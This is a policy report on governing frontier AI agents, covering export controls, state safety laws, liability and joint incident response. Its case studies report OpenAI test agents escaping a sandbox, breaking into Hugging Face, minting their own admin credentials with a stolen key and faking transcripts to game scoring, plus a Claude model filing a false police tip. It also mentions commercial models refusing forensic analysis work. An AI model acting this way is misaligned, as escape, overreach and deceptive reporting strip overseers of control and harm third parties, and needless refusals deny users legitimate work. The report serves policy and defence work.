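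With a passport-based credential, Anthropic could have checked whether a person was allowed to use the models without learning anything else about them. But when an organisation's agents share one key, the developer cannot tell whether a request came from a French engineer or an American colleague. The organisation would have had to check its own staff and pass on the result, and there was no common protocol for sharing it.

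Better identity checks also have drawbacks. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that someone would have to collect and verify sensitive data such as users' nationality. A government that could exclude people precisely might also do it more often, because each exclusion would disrupt fewer of its own citizens. Before building such a system, its designers should settle who may order an exclusion and where the people affected can appeal.

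#### Whether remote use of a model is an export

According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Commerce sent an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce had often sent such letters about computer chips bound for China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

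Harvard Law Review's essay examines the two provisions that Commerce cited. The first, a regulation (15 C.F.R. § 744.22), covers military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China, which makes it an odd basis for a ban on every foreign national. The letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The second, a statutory provision (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

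Both provisions matter only if Anthropic was exporting something. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country counts as an export to that person's home country. But people who use Fable 5 receive answers to their requests, not the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

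Commerce could answer that access gradually gives the technology away, because people can train a rival model on many of the original model's answers, a method called distillation. According to Harvard Law Review, this argument is unconvincing because the export rules already tolerate a similar risk. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the form a computer runs, does not count as an export, although a skilled person can work back from it to the source code.

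Rozenshtein also considers the argument that individual answers could count as controlled technology if they contained information necessary for making cyberattack tools. But the letter restricted the models themselves, regardless of their answers. In January 2026, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

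The order had a firmer basis for Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, since access to weights probably counts as a release. But Rozenshtein points out that applying it to them could have kept away some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

#### How serious the flaw was

The order followed a report from Amazon, where researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known.

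Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an interest in these results because it wanted its product back, but they are specific enough for others to check. If they are right, the withdrawal did little to hinder attackers, who could use a model the order did not cover.

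To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the ban on Fable 5 because Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

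The two sides also had no common scale for judging such flaws. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A technique's score depends on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score low for added ability if other models could do the same. A government could use the scale to set a public threshold for intervening, but its own experts should do the scoring, because developers benefit from low scores.

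Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a fair and transparent process. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards. In July, members of the House proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down advanced models after a catastrophic incident (TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026)). The act would settle who may give the order, but developers would still need identity checks to shut out only some users.

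### The laws that bind developers

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. The table's sources are AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) for the text of SB 53, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and CalMatters (2025) for California's fines.

| | California | New York |
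|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Same |
| Who must publish a safety framework | Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million | Same |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline for reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
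| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Both laws mostly require large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. A developer can choose its own threshold for a dangerous ability, but it breaks the law if it then ignores it. This gives developers a reason to promise little. New York tries to counter this by requiring them to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, while California requires them to describe only how they approach it. New York will also make large developers file a disclosure statement every two years and pay the new office's costs.

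The computing threshold lets a developer tell fairly easily whether the law covers it, but the threshold is a poor measure of danger. A developer that finds a more efficient training method can build an equally capable model with less computing and fall outside both laws. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions.

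Illinois goes further than California and New York with SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits are required every year from 2028. An auditor can catch a developer that publishes a good framework but doesn't follow it, which regulators in California and New York can't easily detect from the developer's own reports.

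The European Union has the strongest powers of the four. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, since the 2nd of that month, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. A first violation in New York would cost the same company at most $1 million, which it might treat as an ordinary expense.

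### One incident with two deadlines

California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same words. The definition includes physical injury from a loss of control. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Suppose that in March 2027 a large developer uses its newest model to maintain its own software, and the model falsifies records to hide its actions from a monitoring program.

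| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, 9 a.m. | An engineer notices gaps in the records |
| Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. | Investigators confirm that the model falsified the records, outside any test, and that the risk is serious |
| Monday 8 March, 9 a.m. | A safety committee formally declares a critical safety incident |

Under New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. The investigators knew enough on Tuesday, so the report is due by 9 a.m. on Friday 5 March, three days before the committee meets. The "reasonable belief" wording is presumably meant to stop developers from counting from the committee's decision, which would move the deadline to Thursday 11 March and let any company delay its report by delaying the meeting.

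California gives the developer 15 days from "discovering" the incident to report it, but the law's definitions do not explain that word. The report is due on 17 March if discovery means Tuesday's confirmation, or on 23 March if it means the committee's decision. Monday's gaps in the records probably don't count as discovery, because they could have had an innocent cause.

The two deadlines differ, but the developer can meet both by sending its report to both offices by Friday, and it can correct the report later. If the evidence on Tuesday also pointed to an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, by 9 a.m. on Wednesday.

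Most harm by AI agents would never trigger these duties. If an agent stole $1,000 from each of 10,000 bank accounts, the $10 million loss would be a hundredth of the $1 billion damage threshold that both laws set for a catastrophe. The reporting duty also falls on developers, not on the organisations that deploy agents, and a bank might discover the theft without the developer knowing. Both states let members of the public file reports, so the bank could report the theft itself, but it might prefer to keep quiet.

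### Who is liable when an agent exceeds its mandate

New York's act gives injured people no new right to sue but leaves their existing rights in place. It also lets a developer argue that someone else caused the harm. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents. They note that the EU's AI Act sorts systems by risk but does not assign responsibility when an agent acts outside its mandate. Courts therefore have to rely on ordinary law, which works better for some disputes than others.

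If a human buyer, rather than the AI agent, had spent $15,000 on servers after the company lowered the buyer's $20,000 limit, the law of agency would usually protect the seller. A company that leads a seller to believe its buyer may spend $20,000 generally has to honour a deal within that limit, unless the seller knew or should have known that the limit had changed. The company could then try to recover its loss from the buyer.

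Nobody can sue an AI agent, but a court can protect the seller by treating the agent's acts as the company's own. A Canadian tribunal took this approach in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Blycha and colleagues also cite *Mobley v Workday*, in which a US court allowed a claim that a supplier of AI screening software had acted as the employer's agent. That ruling only let the case continue, but it suggests that suppliers can share responsibility with the organisations that use their software.

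Ordinary law is less helpful in deciding whether the buying company can pass the loss on to the developer. The contract between them may settle this, but developers usually write those contracts and can limit what they owe. If the contract doesn't cover the question, the company has to show that the model caused the loss, not its own delay in updating the limit.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after the sale. The directive helps people who suffer injury or property damage, so it could apply when a faulty household robot breaks its owner's window. It would not help an owner whose agent overspends their money, such as a company that has paid for servers it didn't want.

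Someone with no contract can also sue the deploying organisation for negligence. Blycha and colleagues reject the defence that nobody could have predicted what the agent did, because courts ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. After so many published cases of agents exceeding their instructions, a deploying organisation should expect that its own might. California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face may help show how much protection courts expect from developers.

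Lawmakers could avoid arguments about fault by imposing strict liability, which would make the deploying organisation pay for any harm its agent causes. This would help victims most when the evidence of fault is in other companies' logs. Blycha and colleagues warn that organisations might stop using agents if they had no practical way to limit or insure the risk. Their warning also supports the legal registry and control system they propose for agents. Strict liability would work best for clear and measurable losses, such as a payment above a recorded limit, because insurers could estimate the cost. Someone would still have to identify the organisation that deployed the agent.

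### International efforts without the main powers

An injured person in one country may need evidence from a developer in another. States have begun to discuss common rules for this, but most of their efforts are voluntary or at an early stage.

On 15 December 2026, the UN General Assembly is due to hold an informal meeting on responsible AI, ahead of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. According to Biometric Update, the meeting is meant to build political support. Because it is informal, it cannot bind anyone, but it may show which governments would negotiate a treaty.

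| Effort | Who supports it | Who is absent | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September 2026 | 22 leaders, including those of Finland, Norway, Canada, Germany and Singapore | The United States and China | Compulsory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared incident reports |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, 9 November 2026 | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | The United States, China, Google and Meta | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |

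The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that some leading developers signed the Paris Call, which sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The signatories could start sharing alerts without waiting for their governments. However, a signatory could also wait weeks to report an incident without clearly breaking its promise.

The absence of the United States and China matters most for compulsory testing, because most leading developers are based there. Other governments can still set conditions for selling a model in their own markets, as the EU does. The EU's market of 450 million people gives it more influence over foreign developers than a small country has.

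Biometric Update also reports that Singapore has proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration in support of negotiations. Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan pointed to two existing bodies as models. The International Telecommunication Union sets technical standards, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries keep their nuclear commitments. An organization that writes a good standard for testing agents may lack both the access and the authority to inspect a developer.

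Technical work has drawn wider participation. In July, the ITU started a group on identity for people and AI agents with the backing of 54 governments, and its security committee now has 25 projects on agents, up from eight a year ago. At the committee's June meeting, 29 of the 42 national delegations came from countries that borrow from the World Bank. These countries often use AI systems that foreign companies build, so the meetings give them a say they otherwise lack. Each government still has to decide whether to make the standards compulsory and whether to accept another country's test results.

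### One uniform rule or several experiments

The argument over uniform rules is most advanced within the United States. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. It told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and the Commerce Department to put conditions on about $21 billion in broadband funding, according to Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026), but it did not cancel any state law. The Justice Department's task force had filed no lawsuits by March. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) identifies the California and New York laws as possible targets.

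The best argument for a single national rule is that developers sell the same model everywhere. Training a separate version for each state would be impractical, so a developer may apply the strictest state's rule to the whole country. People in Texas could then live under a rule that California's voters chose. Legal fees also burden a small developer more than OpenAI, although the strictest duties in California and New York apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million.

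Rules can be harder to satisfy together when they come from different countries. Otsuka and colleagues warn that an agent may meet the EU's transparency rules and still break China's rules on labelling AI-generated content. Following the stricter rule doesn't help if one country requires a label that another forbids.

The argument for experiments is that nobody yet knows which rules work. A 72-hour reporting deadline might produce early warnings or many mistaken reports, while a 15-day deadline might produce better evidence too late to use. From 2027, California and New York will hear about many of the same incidents and can compare the results. Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York changed its law to adopt some of California's key definitions. This will make the comparison useful, because if each state defined an incident differently,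 nobody could tell whether the deadline or the definition had made the difference.

Having several jurisdictions also provides some protection against a central government's mistakes. The federal government's secret review framework produces no public reports, but California and New York will publish anonymous summaries of incidents each year. This protection is limited because neither state could have reversed the June withdrawal.

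A good compromise would use common definitions and a single reporting form, but let requirements for audits, deadlines and fines differ. California and New York already allow for this, since each can accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. In New York, developers would also have to send the state a copy of each federal report.

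No comparable federal rule exists yet. If the federal government overturned the state laws now, developers would be left with only a voluntary framework that the public cannot read, in place of the states' differing duties. Congress could avoid that gap by passing the national reporting rule and leaving the state laws in place until it takes effect.

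## Responding together when an agent causes harm

Reporting laws help regulators learn about a serious incident, but the organisations involved have to stop the agent and repair the damage. Each may have only part of the evidence and part of the power to act. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face found the intruders but didn't know whose they were, and OpenAI, which could have switched the agents off, didn't know where they had gone.

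### The steps of a joint response

Suppose a travel company's agent starts booking hotel rooms that no customer has asked for, on three booking sites. A full response has seven steps:

| Step | Who must act | What goes wrong if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the harm | Whoever notices first: a site, a hotel or the travel company | Each site sees a few odd bookings and treats them as ordinary errors |
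| 2. Identify the agent and its principal | The credential issuer and the travel company | The sites can block an account but don't know whom to call |
| 3. Stop the agent | The travel company or its AI supplier, and each site on its own pages | The agent carries on at the site that hasn't blocked it |
| 4. Withdraw its credentials and payments | The credential issuer and the bank | Another copy of the agent uses the same credential or card |
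| 5. Preserve and join the records | Everyone who handled a booking | Nobody can separate the false bookings from the genuine ones |
| 6. Repair the damage | The hotels, sites and bank reverse the bookings, and the travel company fixes the agent | Rooms stay empty, or real customers lose theirs |
| 7. Assign responsibility | The companies under their contracts, then regulators and courts | Whoever happened to pay bears the loss |

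The steps can overlap. A site should block a suspicious account at once and look for its owner afterwards. But the travel company should copy the agent's records before deleting anything, because they may be the only evidence of why it made the bookings.

Before an incident, each company should also have a contact at each of the others who can act at night without a manager's approval. Otherwise a warning may go to a customer-service address and reach only another AI agent, not a person who can act on it.

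### Two investigations of one break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and ran the agents in an environment without direct internet access. OpenAI explains in its technical report that the agents got out through flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software. They then entered Hugging Face using login details that its users had left exposed online.

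*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for the AI evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

The timeline below combines OpenAI's report with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

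| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Traces an alert to agents in a security test, but lets the test continue | |
| 5 July | Finds that agents have taken over the internal service, shuts it down and cancels their credentials | |
| 7 July | Resumes the tests on a rebuilt service, and agents reach the internet the next day | |
| 11–13 July | Does not notice that its agents are attacking Hugging Face | Agents gain access to its systems |
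| By 16 July | | Contains the intrusion, tells law enforcement and publishes what it knows |
| 17 July | Asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data | |
| 19 July | Investigates a new alert about its own systems | |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and gets in touch | Replies that it has already replaced two of them |
| 21 July | Announces that its models were responsible | |

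OpenAI's monitoring picked up warning signs on 27 June and 5 July, but the people who saw them did not act strongly enough. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the agents had a message board or how much it mattered.

In June, the default was to continue the test unless somebody had a reason to stop it. OpenAI has since reversed that default. Staff should now pause an activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI also plans to decide in advance who may pause a system, who tells affected organisations and who approves a restart.

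OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact three days before they realized that OpenAI's agents were the intruders. OpenAI had asked about its own data as a customer, and Hugging Face could not tell from that question that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The companies made the connection on 20 July because both had found the same credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server, and both investigations had turned up the same account at an outside storage company.

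By then, nine days had passed since the agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's machines. In less than 13 hours, they had gone from one machine to administrator-level access in several parts of the company's infrastructure. If companies share information only after a public announcement, their response will be far too slow for such an attack.

Hugging Face's investigators also had trouble using AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models they tried first blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. They then used GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers, and finished within hours. Biometric Update describes programmes through which OpenAI and Anthropic give approved security users more access. AI companies could use these programmes to approve incident responders before an attack, when there is time to check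 who they are.

### Why a halt across platforms is difficult

Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its systems, but it could not stop the programs running at OpenAI. On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's tests were taking over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure. Some found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left in storage, and used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials. Revoking credentials achieves little if an attacker has the key to issue more, so the issuer also has to replace the key.

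Finding every copy took time even within one company. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work with the model family mainly responsible, and that it then found another version on 29 July. A halt across several companies would require each to search its own systems for copies.

Stock markets have a well-tested way to halt all trading at once. In the United States, trading normally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7%. It stops again if the fall reaches 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. The exchanges know these thresholds in advance, their regulator has approved them, and everyone can watch the same index. AI agents have no equivalent thresholds, regulatory approval or shared index.

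#### No convening body

The attack on Hugging Face also passed through a storage company and a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. None of the companies could give orders to all the others. Within a federation, the operator of the shared infrastructure could halt at least the activity that passes through it. Reid and colleagues find no central authority that could do so in open environments.

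The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, is working on standards for suspending agents and keeping auditable records. As Biometric Update points out, such standards cannot determine who must follow them or what happens to those who don't.

#### No shared threshold

Each platform sees only part of an agent's activity. Suppose five marketplaces would each suspend an operator after 500 suspicious actions in an hour. If an operator's agents take 200 such actions on each marketplace in an hour, the total is 1,000, but no marketplace suspends the operator.

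Allowing any platform to stop all the others would create a different problem, because one platform's false alarm would halt them all. If ten platforms each have a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, and one alarm is enough for a general halt, there will be a false halt about every ten days. Requiring two platforms to raise an alarm on the same day reduces false halts to about one every 234 days, but it delays the response to a real attack until the second alarm. The calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, which is unlikely if the platforms share a detection model.

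A good compromise would be to briefly pause high-risk actions, such as large payments, after a single alarm, and to stop everything only after a second alarm. Agents would also need to be able to stop safely. A share order can usually wait 15 minutes, but an agent that stops after paying for a flight and before entering the passenger's name may leave someone without a seat.

#### Uncertain legal cover

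A marketplace that wrongly stops an agent may face a claim from the agent's principal for lost business. If several marketplaces agree to shut out one company's agents, competition authorities may suspect a boycott. A marketplace that does nothing could face a negligence claim from the people the agent harms. If the marketplace is unsure whether to act, its lawyers may well advise waiting for more evidence.

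Members of a federation could deal with much of this in their agreement. They could agree in advance not to sue over a short halt that follows a published threshold, provided the platform acted in good faith and someone independent reviews the decision. Outsiders have not signed the agreement, so protection against their claims would need legislation.

### How to join separate logs

After a halt, investigators need to establish what happened from the records of several organisations. In the $15,000 server purchase, the buying company cut its agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during the negotiation. Suppose the logs contain these entries:

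| Whose log | Entry for deal 7431 | Time on that organisation's clock |
|---|---|---|
| Buying company | Limit lowered to $10,000 | 14:02 |
| Marketplace | Agent accepts $15,000 | 14:04 |
| Seller | Acceptance received from marketplace | 14:01 |

Investigators can use the deal number to match the entries. But the entries show the seller receiving the acceptance three minutes before the agent gave it, so at least one clock is wrong. If the marketplace's clock was four minutes fast, the agent closed the deal at 14:00, when it still had authority to spend $15,000. If the seller's clock was slow, the agent may have exceeded its limit. Responsibility for the purchase could depend on which clock was right.

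Better records would avoid the dispute, and they require three things.

Every participant records the same identifiers for the agent, its principal and the transaction. In OpenAI's tests, many agents shared one credential for the internal service, so the credential alone could not show which agent had done what.

**Signed records.** Each participant signs its messages and returns a signed receipt for every message it receives. If the company had sent the new limit to the marketplace, and the marketplace's record of the deal referred to its receipt for that message, everyone could see that the limit changed before the deal without having to trust anyone's clock.

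In **tamper-evident storage**, each log entry contains a hash of the previous entry, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. A company that edits an old entry then has to recalculate all the later hashes. It could still do this in private, so it also sends the latest hash to an outside organisation, perhaps every ten minutes. The organisation cannot read the log from the hash, but can later use it to check that the company hasn't changed the earlier entries. The company can make undetected changes only to entries added since it last sent a hash.

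These measures work best for agents that follow the rules. An agent that breaks into a system does not present its own credential, so investigators have to match other traces, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did with the stolen credentials. Companies could exchange such traces automatically. If Hugging Face had found the OpenAI server's name by 16 July and circulated it, OpenAI could have recognised the name that day.

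#### What a signature does not prove

A valid signature proves that someone with the right key signed exactly this record. It doesn't prove that the record is true, that nothing is missing, that the key's owner was the one who signed, or that the principal wanted what the agent did.

A transcript can be misleading even if its signature is valid. OpenAI's agents, for example, developed a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, because they wrongly expected the test's scoring software to check how they had reached their answers. Wijk and colleagues found such substitutions, all on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

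OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The best protection is therefore a second record, made by a system that the agent cannot change. The other party's records also help. If a seller holds a signed receipt for a message missing from the buyer's log, the buyer has to explain the gap. But comparing the two logs won't reveal an event that both sides left out.

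### Investigating the break-in and assigning responsibility

The institutions that became involved in the Hugging Face case had very different powers:

| Institution | When it knew | What it could stop | How it investigated | What it did later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | First warnings by June, the link to Hugging Face on 20 July | The agents, tests and models | Its own records, with outside security advisers | Shut down the models, published a report and changed its response rules |
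| Hugging Face | By 16 July, but not who was responsible until 20 July | Access to its own systems | Its record of the attackers' actions | Closed the flaws and replaced credentials |
| METR | After the attack | Nothing | Six days at OpenAI's offices from 29 July | Published its findings on 26 August |
| California | After the attack | Nothing at the time, though a court could order changes | A subpoena in October | Sued OpenAI on 16 November |
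| European Commission | After the attack | Nothing at the time, though it can restrict sales and impose fines | Information requests from October | Was still assessing the replies on 6 December |

#### METR's investigation

Only OpenAI could have stopped the agents at their source, and it also controlled most of the evidence about why they acted. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company inferred from what it could see that the agents were trying to cheat on the test. It believed they had expected to find the test's solutions on its platform. Wijk and colleagues, who had about 1,300 transcripts and the message board, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. If that was the main motive, hiding the solutions would not remove the agents' reason to attack.

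METR's access still depended on OpenAI, which set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. OpenAI also invited them back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. But OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside the investigation's scope, so the investigators could not judge the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. They also admit that, when writing the report, they considered whether other companies would invite investigators in future.

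METR has called for deeper investigations that would trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and check whether the developer's remedies work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such investigations could take weeks or months, so METR suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower inquiry.

#### Repair

Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and advised its users to replace theirs. OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software behind the internal service, about the flaws and helped test the fixes. Fixing the software protects other companies that use it, which neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face could do alone.

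Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted the response to go further. He called for $100 million of computing resources for cyber defence and for details to be released so that others could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

#### The American inquiries

California's main AI safety law did not require OpenAI to report the attack, as KQED explains in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The state therefore sued under its unfair competition law and its rules on public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous.

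OpenAI told CBS News that the California attorney general's lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack appears to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, but the court might count differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits, could matter much more than the penalties.

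Other states made overlapping demands. In August, a group of Republican attorneys general warned OpenAI to preserve its records, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) covers all materials on the intrusion, the unreleased model and OpenAI's internal review. Alabama then issued its own subpoena, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A shared store of records would spare OpenAI from assembling the same evidence repeatedly and help the investigators notice if the company gave them different answers.

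#### The European inquiry

The Commission sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It included Anthropic because Claude models had gained access to three outside organisations' systems during tests. The Commission wanted to know whether the incidents had affected organisations in the EU, Bloomberg reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

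*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission could open a formal investigation in December or January, but had not announced one by 6 December. The AI Act exempts research, so the main legal question is whether it applies at all. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research, but some legal experts doubt that the law covers this.

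### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On the night of 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It claimed to have seen someone matching a description near the scene. Anthropic was having the model invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

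The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic ended the test process and added a check for future tests. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the company also briefed the White House and notified the other government agencies whose sites its models had used.

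The police said the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip was unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell the police, 81 days in all. A 72-hour reporting deadline that started at discovery would have shortened the delay by only six days. Anthropic could have shortened it far more by checking forms before the model submitted them, or by reviewing the test's records each day.

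The police had a copy of the tip from the first night, but nothing marked it as the work of an agent. Similarly, Hugging Face had thousands of records of an attack but could not identify the attacker. Each organisation had to wait for the AI company to recognise its own agent. If the form had included an identifier and a contact address, the police could have called Anthropic the next morning, provided someone had found the tip in the spam folder.

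That is a reason to share reports of near misses as well as serious harm. If other agencies had known about the tip in July, they could have searched their own spam for similar messages. Singapore's foreign minister has proposed cross-border incident reporting as an early step in international cooperation. A useful report would give the time, the systems involved and the traces to search for, and could be sent within hours, even if the cause was still unknown.

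Companies may hesitate to write such reports if the reports can be used as evidence against them. California's lawsuit relies partly on OpenAI's own count of incidents. American pilots, by contrast, can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI agents could protect prompt reports of near misses while still letting people who are harmed sue.

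### From tests to ordinary use

The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked under unusual conditions. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards, and the main model was a research prototype trained to be highly persistent. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In OpenAI's later experiments, the model's tendency to attack other infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses.

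We therefore can't infer from the incident how often agents in ordinary use would do the same. We can't infer it from the count of 80 losses of control either, because nobody has published the number of test runs that count came from. But even if attacks were a hundred times rarer in ordinary use, there might still be too many at a large scale. If one test run in 100 led to an attack, and only one ordinary task in 10,000 did, a million ordinary tasks would still lead to 100 attacks. Customers also give agents impossible tasks, such as buying a ticket for a sold-out concert.

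These incidents were in one respect easier to respond to than incidents in ordinary use would be, because OpenAI and Anthropic had each developed the model, deployed the agents and set their tasks. Once the company was identified, it was clear who could stop the agents and who held the records. With a customer's agent, the developer might have to ask the deploying organisation for its logs, and the deploying organisation might have to ask the principal what it had authorised. No bank had to freeze a payment in either case, and no one used a contract to settle who would pay for the damage. Organisations that want to know whether they could manage those steps will have to rehearse them together.

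## Telling useful checks from harmful fragmentation

A rehearsal can show whether several institutions can stop an agent together. In ordinary use, the amount of harm they prevent depends more on how their decisions combine than on how many institutions there are, as simple arithmetic shows.

Suppose three governance centres, such as a bank, a marketplace and a credential issuer, each check what an agent is about to do. Each blocks 80% of harmful actions and 5% of legitimate ones. These figures are illustrative.

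| How the decisions combine | Harmful actions that pass | Legitimate actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| One centre decides alone | 20% | 5% |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Two of the three must approve | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| Any one approval is enough | 48.8% | About 0.01% |
| The three always err together | 20% | 5% |

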